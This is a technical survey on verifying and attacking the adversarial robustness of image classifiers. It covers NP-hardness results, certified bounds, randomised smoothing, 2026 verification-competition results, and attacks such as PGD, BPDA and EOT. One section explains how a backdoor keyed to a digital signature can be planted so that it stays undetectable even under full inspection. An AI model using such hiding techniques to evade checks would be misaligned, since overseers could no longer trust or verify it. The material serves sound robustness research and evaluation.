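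Katz and colleagues used a different test to exclude fractions. For a small number ε, they required relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. Both terms are zero at x = 0.5, so the test accepts a value it should exclude. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) reported this error and a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that solutions are short enough to check quickly. They repaired both and proved a stronger result, that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in the family) for networks with one output and a single layer of ReLUs, even if the weights may take only one negative value, one positive value and zero. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs there are.

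Even a rough estimate of the safe distance, such as one guaranteed to be at least half the true value, can be too hard to compute efficiently. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the distance to the nearest error, where n is the number of neurons and the o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since ln n is about 7 for a thousand neurons and 14 for a million, the guaranteed distance may have to be many times too small. The theorem does not cover the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances used in most image experiments.

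### A model built to pass every test

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest contractor hired by a company to train a classifier. The contractor trains a good classifier and then adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change the answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

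Their general construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that anyone can check but only the key's owner can produce. The modified classifier treats part of its input as a message and some of the fine detail as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its output. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the unmodified classifier. The contractor holds the key and can therefore write a valid signature into the fine detail of any input. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers give different outputs.

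If the honest classifier is robust, the resulting classifier appears equally robust under every efficient test, although an adversarial example lies close to every input. Its robust accuracy is zero, but its empirical robust accuracy, the upper bound that attacks provide, is as high as the honest classifier's, and no feasible amount of extra attacking will lower it.

The signature construction hides the backdoor from testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers, but someone who examined the program might notice that it checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction for certain learning methods that start from randomly drawn features. The contractor tampers only with the random numbers, and the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. Both constructions rely on standard cryptographic assumptions,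 which are stronger than P ≠ NP because they require certain problems to be hard on typical cases, not only on the worst ones.

A backdoor that stays hidden under full inspection would also limit certification. A valid certification method cannot certify the backdoored model. If an efficient method of this kind certified the honestly trained model, it would distinguish the two, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. No valid and efficient method could therefore certify either model.

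This does not show that a network trained in good faith contains anything similar. The result may not even cover the most common kind of deliberate backdoor, which an attacker plants by corrupting the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that these backdoors are not cryptographic.

### What a good detector would imply

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for changes of up to ε can be turned into a robust classifier for changes of up to ε/2, even though the detector doesn't have to find the correct label for the examples it rejects.

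Suppose a system with a detector gives the right label on an unmodified image x and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects the image. The new classifier receives an image z, searches everything within ε/2 of z until it finds an image that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that image. If z is within ε/2 of x, the search must succeed, because x is in the searched region and the system accepts it. Any other accepted image in that region is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the system gives it the right label too. The new classifier is therefore correct at every point within ε/2 of x.

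The search is too slow for the classifier to be usable in practice, but the argument gives readers a way to check a detector's published score. A claim of 90% robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, counted as above, implies that a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 90% at 4/255 exists and that the detector in effect specifies it. If years of work on robust classifiers have produced nothing close to that figure, the evaluation probably overstated the detector's robustness. Tramèr applied the check to more than a dozen published detectors and found that most of the claims implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already evaded ten detectors by attacking them directly.

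The check can cast doubt on a claim but cannot refute it. Yang and colleagues' theorem on separated classes shows that perfectly robust classifiers exist on some datasets, if we ignore how they would be computed, and a detector might conceivably be the first practical step towards one. The reduction also requires the detector to work against every change within ε. A detector that catches 90% of the outputs of one particular attack has not met this condition, so its score implies nothing about classifiers.

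### Worst-case hardness and actual networks

NP-hardness is a property of a whole family of problems. It means that any fast method must fail on some networks, and the networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, which nobody would train for image recognition. Katz and colleagues expected their own method, Reluplex, to be slow in the worst case but found it reasonably fast in practice. They tested it on 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

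The hardness also affects attackers, because finding an adversarial example and proving that none exists are two outcomes of the same search. A network could therefore in principle be vulnerable in a way that nobody can discover. In ordinary image networks, though, PGD usually finds adversarial examples in seconds. The theorems limit how reliably anyone can recognise a robust network, but they do not imply that robust networks are impossible or even rare.

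### Splitting the problem into cases

Exact verification constructs a certificate, the kind of proof that certified accuracy counts, by going through the patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. For each ReLU with input z and output a, it considers two cases:

- active: z ≥ 0 and a = z
- inactive: z ≤ 0 and a = 0

Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, a linear program determines whether any allowed input that fits this pattern gets a wrong label. If any pattern yields such an input, the verifier has found an adversarial example. If none does, the network is robust on all the allowed inputs. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

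The number of cases is usually far below 2ⁿ because the perturbation set is small. If a ReLU's input z stays between 2 and 3 for every allowed input to the network, the ReLU is always active and needs no split. With 20 undecided ReLUs out of 300, about a million patterns remain instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the verifier can often discard thousands of them at once by showing that no error is possible under the cases chosen so far. Reluplex starts with values that break some of the constraints, including a = relu(z), and corrects them one at a time. It splits a ReLU only when these corrections do not settle it.

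### Bounds that are cheap but loose

A faster approach computes, for every neuron, a range that contains all of its possible values. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each input and works forward through the layers. If the final range of the margin is entirely positive, the classifier is correct on the whole set. If the range includes zero or negative numbers, the method returns no answer. The ranges are always valid but may be much too wide, as a function of one input shows:

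f(x) = 0.5 + relu(x) − relu(x), for x between −1 and 1

The two ReLU terms cancel, so f is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds relu(x) by [0, 1] and −relu(x) by [−1, 0]. Adding these to 0.5 gives [−0.5, 1.5], which includes negative values, so the proof that f is positive fails. Reaching −0.5 would require relu(x) to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, but the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x. In a deep network, this loss of information recurs at every layer, and the ranges can become too wide to be useful.

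Linear bound propagation loses less because it keeps an expression in x for longer. On [−1, 1], the graph of relu(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above any line αx with α between 0 and 1. To get a lower bound on f, the verifier replaces the added ReLU with αx and the subtracted one with (x + 1)/2, which gives

f(x) ≥ 0.5 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = (α − 0.5)x

With α = 0 or α = 1, the lowest value of this expression is −0.5, the same as with intervals. With α = 0.5, it is 0, which is halfway from −0.5 to the true value of 0.5 but still doesn't prove that f is positive. The verifier can complete the proof with little computation by splitting the ReLU into two cases. When x is negative, both terms are 0 and f is 0.5. When x is positive, both terms equal x and cancel, so f is again 0.5.

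The most successful current verifiers combine these steps in a method called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds, improve the slopes, and split ReLUs only where the bounds are still too loose. In α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the University of Illinois and partner institutions, α stands for the slopes and β for the terms that carry the conditions from each split into the bounds.

Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. Certified training includes a computed bound in the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is tight. Interval bounds, though crude, have often produced better networks than more precise bounds. Researchers attribute this to the training loss, which tends to change abruptly under the more precise bounds and is therefore hard to minimise. However, a network with tight interval bounds can represent fewer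 functions, and it usually classifies unmodified images less accurately.

### Randomised smoothing

Branch and bound has to follow the calculation through every layer, which is slow for large networks, whereas randomised smoothing only needs to run the network many times. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the guarantee that most later work uses. The method builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, and the guarantee applies only to g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label.

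Let pA be the probability that f gives the most frequent label, A, to a noisy copy of the image, and pB the probability of the runner-up, B. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

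The formula assumes the worst f that fits the two probabilities. An adversary who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The probability of A falls most if f assigns A to everything on one side of a flat boundary and the adversary moves the cloud straight towards the other side. It then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), while the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These two values become equal at r = R. In the example, both reach 0.5 after a move of 0.64. No formula that uses only pA and pB can guarantee a larger radius, but the true safe distance is often larger because the boundary of an actual network is rarely so unfavourable.

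Nobody knows pA exactly, so the method estimates it from random samples and uses a lower confidence limit. The table shows how the number of samples affects the radius for σ = 0.5 and a confidence of 99.9%, with pB set to its highest possible value, 1 − pA.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on pA if 90% get label A | Certified radius | Radius if every copy gets label A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
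| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

More samples bring the radius closer to 0.64 but not past it, because that limit depends on f and σ. The last column shows a separate limit, since even perfect agreement among 100,000 copies does not certify a radius of 2. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image at this confidence level, so each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which allows one false certificate in 1,000 on average. Increasing σ enlarges the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but makes the images harder for f to recognise.

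Smoothing works for networks that are too large for exact verification. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of the ImageNet test images they tried at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and later methods have raised that share. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, moves each value by about a third of one 8-bit step, although the adversary may concentrate it on a few pixels. The method is much less suited to ℓ∞ budgets. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5, f must then give the same label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies.

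The same reasoning extends to other kinds of randomness. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the guarantee to a limit on how far a classifier's output can shift when one noise distribution replaces another, and applies it to adversaries who change labels in the training data. Smoothing also partly avoids the backdoor problem, because the noise scrambles a signature hidden in the fine detail of an input, and the certificate for the smoothed classifier g holds even if the base classifier f contains a backdoor.

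### Certified accuracy in practice

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes results for six image networks produced by certified training, which Kaulen describes as state of the art. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and stopped after 1,000 seconds on any image it had not settled. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 by 64 images. The last column adds the unsettled images to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have on the test images if the other results are correct.

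| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
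| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the two bounds are less than 1.5 percentage points apart, so the robustness of these networks is known almost exactly, and it is low. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network had an empirical robust accuracy of 46% at the same budget, and the leading networks on public leaderboards now exceed 70% after standard attacks. Those figures are upper bounds for other networks, so their distance from the certified figures does not measure how loose the proofs are. For these two networks, about 98% of the uncertified images have a known error, either on the unmodified image or on an altered one. The main drawback here is that making the proof possible lowers the network's accuracy.

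The proofs are less conclusive at 2/255. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust, since its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%. Settling which is more robust takes computing time. Across all six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days.

Published certified figures are hard to compare for other reasons as well. *CTBench*, a software library and benchmark for certified training, found that studies used different training schedules and verifiers and often tuned their methods badly. Under equal conditions and with careful tuning, almost every method beat its published score, and the apparent lead of the newest ones shrank considerably. A method can also look better simply because its developers chose a different trade-off between clean and certified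 accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared methods across the full range of trade-offs each offers and likewise found that earlier advances were smaller than researchers had assumed.

### The 2026 verification competition

The VNN-COMP competition shows what verifiers can handle. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property to prove or refute and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

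That share depends heavily on the choice of questions. Almost a third of them concern very small text classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these. The results for individual groups vary much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
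| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is large, but some of its questions let the adversary change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images that simple bounds could already certify and those on which PGD could find an error. For the six networks produced by certified training, Kaulen deliberately chose many images that had taken a long time to verify, and the winning tool settled 38 of 60. Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks. Verifiers once took days on some of these questions or never finished, but in 2026 three tools answered all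 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

The organisers counted at least one wrong answer from eight of the thirteen tools. The totals were 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These figures include cases in which a tool reported an error in the network but supplied no valid example of it, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded wrong answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

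The count can also miss false proofs. Nobody knows the correct answer to most of the questions, so the organisers reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the 200 vision-transformer questions, ACT reported a proof for every one, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody had found a counterexample. The results don't show whether ACT has a better method for these networks or some of its 77 additional proofs are false.

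Two groups of questions address this weakness. The first applies the 3-SAT construction to 50 puzzles with solutions and 50 without, producing networks whose correct answers are known. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on these 100 questions. The second, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on this group. Even α,β-CROWN, the best verifier available, is a large program that can be wrong, and its only wrong answer was also in this group.

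### When a certificate does not hold

Rounding can invalidate a proof even if the verifier has no bugs. Many proofs treat the network's values as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. For example, if a network adds 100,000,000 to a value and later subtracts it, exact arithmetic returns the original value. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are eight apart, so a value of 1 comes back as 0. A proof that the value is always at least 1 would then hold in exact arithmetic but not for the running program. Ordinary networks have much smaller rounding errors, but these still matter when the margin is close to zero. Two computers can give different results for such an input because they add the same numbers in a different order.

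The competition had to change its rules because of this. In earlier years, a counterexample could exceed the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another claimed to refute it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both counted as correct. Since 2026, the input must be within the limits, with no tolerance. If the network's output meets the condition for an error only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the example can't be used against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. One verifier, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on a CPU.

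A valid certificate is limited to the inputs that somebody checked. The 35.49% in the table is the share of CIFAR-10 test images around which the network makes no error. It estimates the share for new images from the same source, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, but doesn't show which new images are safe. A user can run the verifier on a new image, but without the true label this can prove only that the prediction stays the same around that image, and the prediction may be wrong. Proofs can cover more when a network has few input values. Some of the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole regions of possible flight situations, which is practical with five input values but not with the 3,072 of a small colour image.

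The proof also applies only to the stated set of changes. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 does not cover a rotated image, a sticker or a change of 9/255. Tramèr and colleagues used altered digits to show that a correct proof can guarantee the wrong label if the set is too large.

To catch errors that come from the verifier itself, researchers are developing tools that write out each proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition, which so far requires evidence only when a tool claims to have found an error in the network.

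## What attacks measure, and why they fail

An attack estimates the inner maximum in the definition of adversarial risk by searching the perturbation set for the point with the highest loss. If the attack finds no error, either the model is robust on that input or the search missed one. Both cases produce the same score, so an evaluator has to know how the search works and how it can fail.

### The fast gradient sign method

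The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda, estimates the maximum in a single step. Close to an input x, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. As with the linear classifier, the adversary can choose each δᵢ separately and does best by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. For a deep network, though, the approximation may hold only for changes much smaller than ε. Suppose that in a problem with two classes the loss is 0.3 at the original image, 1.2 a third of the way along the step and 0.4 at the end of it. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong label, so there is an error on the way. The method checks only the end point and misses it.

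Carlini and colleagues stress that nobody intended the method as a strong test. It can still eliminate most of an undefended network's accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained one MNIST network in the ordinary way, and the attack reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

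1. Choose a random starting point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the image as robust only if no run has found an error.

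Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

where Π is the projection back onto the perturbation set. Take a pixel with an original value of 0.50, a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01, and let the random start put it at 0.52. If its gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 0.53. The second would move it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If changes to other pixels later make its gradient negative, the pixel moves back down. The fast gradient sign method cannot make this correction.

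Mądry and colleagues attacked their two adversarially trained networks with increasing effort. Within each column, only the attack changes:

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
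| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

On MNIST, the strongest attack caused more than twice as many misclassifications as the single-step attack. The step size was 0.01, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4. The allowed range was 0.6 wide, so a pixel that started at the wrong end could not reach the other end in 40 steps.

Mądry and colleagues found similar losses even after 100,000 restarts on the same image, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher losses than PGD. The table gives reason for some caution even for their own networks, since 20 restarts lowered the MNIST score by another 2.5 points. A small difference in loss is enough to change the label of an image near the boundary between two classes. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are useful for finding higher losses.

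### Searching for the nearest error

PGD fixes a budget and looks for the highest loss. A minimum-distance attack has no budget and looks for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did. For a chosen wrong label t, the problem is to

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

A label changes abruptly, so the condition C(x + δ) = t provides no gradient. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty based on the logits. If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i, the quantity

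h(x′) = (highest Z(x′)ᵢ among the labels other than t) − Z(x′)ₜ

is negative exactly when the network returns t. In its simplest form, the attack then minimises D(x, x + δ) + c · max(h(x + δ), 0) by gradient descent. If the constant c is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone and pay the penalty. If it is too large, the search pays little attention to distance and changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore runs several times and finds a suitable c by binary search.

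This works best for the ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient is zero for all the others. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes, the ℓ∞ version of the attack lowers a limit τ on the change to any pixel until it can no longer find a solution. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly and, after each run, freezes the pixels that contributed least, until changing the remaining pixels can no longer cause an error.

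Sorting the distances that the attack finds gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε from one set of runs, whereas PGD needs a new run for every budget. When the attack has no budget, its success rate doesn't measure the model's robustness, because a working attack should always succeed. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the median or mean distance.

### When the search is at fault

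Mistakes in applying an attack are hard to notice because they make the defence look good. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) repeated the evaluations of seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be flawed, and corrected the attacks. They ran AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy and with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The table gives the robust accuracy on 100 test images per model.

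| Defence | Main problem in the original attack | Original attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, logit ratio | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defensive distillation | Saturated loss | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Steps too small | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps too small, wrong objective | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
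| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Noisy gradients | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |

A score based on 100 images can easily be several percentage points off, but that cannot account for drops of this size. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. At 0.5 the adversary can turn every image grey, so any MNIST score far above 10% means the attack failed.

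The simplest mistake is to run an attack for too few steps. Ten steps left the ensemble with an accuracy of 48%, and a hundred reduced it to zero. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although in one study an attack needed a million. They suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. There is no good reason to limit the number, since an adversary who can compute 100 gradients can almost always compute 1,000.

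The right number of steps also depends on the step size. Ten steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.01, about a third of a budget of 8/255. Very large steps can jump back and forth across a narrow region of high loss without landing in it. The original attacks on the two detectors in the table followed the raw gradient without rescaling it, so they hardly moved where the gradient was tiny. Using only the sign of the gradient avoids this problem, because every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step.

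A flat loss curve shows only that a search has stopped improving. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) argues that these curves also don't separate strong models from weak ones, because two robustly trained Fashion-MNIST networks had similar curves but accuracies of 8% and 68%. This evidence is weak because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks scored 73% and 75%, and the large gap appeared only at ε = 0.2.

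### Saturated losses and wrong objectives

Defensive distillation is a training method that makes a network's logits very large. If the correct label's logit is 200 higher than any other, the softmax score of every other label is at most e⁻²⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁸⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds these scores to 0 and the correct label's score to 1. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the score minus 1 for the correct label and the score itself for the others. All of these gradients are therefore exactly 0, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

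Dividing all the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing the network's answer on any image. The lead shrinks to 2, so the runner-up's score is about 14% of the winner's. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) used this kind of rescaling, with two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. AutoPGD shows the same effect in the table, leaving 99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the logit ratio.

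Saturation can occur without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two ordinary networks trained to read marks on ballots. The networks had become so confident that their scores rounded to exactly 0 and 1. A modified logit loss overcame the problem.

No loss is best for attacking every defence. Against the detector in the third row of the table, attacks using the logit ratio left 68% accuracy, while those using cross-entropy left 3%. Deep neural rejection adds a "reject" label for suspicious inputs. An attack that only tries to lower the score of the correct label may push the image into this class, which counts as a success for the defence, so Pintor and colleagues changed the attack's objective to avoid the class. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying every wrong label as a target in turn. In practice this sometimes beats an untargeted attack because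 it gives the search a different objective, although it should never beat an ideal untargeted attack, which may choose any of these labels.

Some attacks fail because of programming errors. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had been misclassified. The evaluator then recorded a failed attack even though the search had already found an adversarial example.

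### Gradient masking and a rounded input

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients do not help an attack find them. Training can cause it unintentionally. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on fast gradient sign examples with a large budget learned to handle the narrow range of changes this method produces, but had no robustness against PGD.

A defence may also mask its gradients by design. Consider a classifier with two inputs that first rounds each to the nearest 0.1, written r(x), and then computes

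s = r(x₁) − r(x₂) − 0.05

The classifier outputs "yes" if s is positive and "no" otherwise. For the input (0.58, 0.42), the rounded values are 0.6 and 0.4, so s is 0.15 and the classifier correctly outputs "yes". The adversary may change each value by up to 0.04.

Because r is a step function, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The gradient of the loss is therefore also zero almost everywhere. Each PGD step uses the sign of the gradient, which is zero when the gradient is zero, so PGD that starts at (0.58, 0.42) stays there however many steps the evaluator allows, and the evaluator counts this input as robust. But the adversary is allowed to submit (0.54, 0.46). Both values round to 0.5, s falls to −0.05, and the classifier wrongly answers "no".

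The evaluator can find this error by keeping the rounding when computing the model's answer but treating r as the identity function, with a slope of 1, when computing the gradient. The gradient then shows that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ will lower s. A step of 0.02 leads to (0.56, 0.44), which still rounds to 0.6 and 0.4, so s does not change. The next step leads to (0.54, 0.46), where the model gives the wrong answer.

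Without rounding, s would be 0.11 at the original input and 0.03 in the worst case, so the linear classifier would withstand every allowed change. Rounding therefore causes the error and also prevents PGD from finding it.

A random start might have found the error by luck. Each value has a one-in-eight chance of starting beyond its jump, so the chance that both do is 1 in 64. With more inputs, the chance can be far smaller. If an image has 100 such pixels and at least half must round the other way to change the answer, the chance is below 1 in 10¹⁷ per start.

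### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They found it in seven of nine defences from one conference and described three forms, with a way to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model has no usable slope, as with rounding, or because the computation is numerically unstable. Evaluators can work around them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which generalises the trick used on the rounded input. They run the exact model forwards and replace the part that causes the problem with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If a defence only cleans up an image before it is classified, and the cleaned image is close to the original, the identity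 function often works as the approximation.

Other defences need a better substitute. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. Such a substitute makes each step of the attack less accurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless. In the rounding example, the classifier without rounding makes no error within the budget, so an attack that left out the rounding on the forward pass would find none.

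Stochastic gradients come from defences that use fresh random numbers for every input, for example to resize the image or switch off some neurons. A gradient computed from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step of the attack. Suppose a pixel's true average gradient is 0.1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 100 draws 84%, and the average of 1,000 draws 99.9%. A slight advantage on each pixel adds up over thousands of pixels, so an attack may not need many draws. Ten per step were enough to defeat one defence that randomly switched off neurons.

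Carlini and colleagues also suggest a simple check: fix the random numbers and attack the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, probably another fault in the attack.

Vanishing and exploding gradients typically arise when a defence passes the image through a long loop of computations before classifying it. The gradient is a product of one factor per stage. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷, so the gradient becomes too small or too large to guide the attack usefully.

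The remedy is a change of variable. Suppose a purifier g replaces each image with a similar one from a set meant to represent natural images. The evaluator looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then searches over z instead of over images. The calculation can then omit the purifier's loop, because the attack tries only images that the loop would not alter. Real purifiers may alter even images that they should leave unchanged, and Athalye and colleagues sometimes had to use BPDA instead.

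The same difficulty has returned with purifiers based on diffusion models, which remove noise from an image over many steps. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, evaluations of these defences have used incorrect gradients, and a newer tool, DiffBreak, computes the gradients correctly.

### Attacks that do not use the model's gradients

Gradient-free attacks estimate the gradient of the loss by querying the model. The most direct method nudges one pixel value up and then down by a small amount and compares the results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating the full gradient takes 6,144 queries. SPSA uses fewer queries by nudging all the pixels at once in random directions and averaging many estimates. On the rounded classifier, a nudge of 0.001 doesn't change the loss, but a nudge of 0.05 crosses a jump, and the resulting change in loss gives the attack a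 direction to follow.

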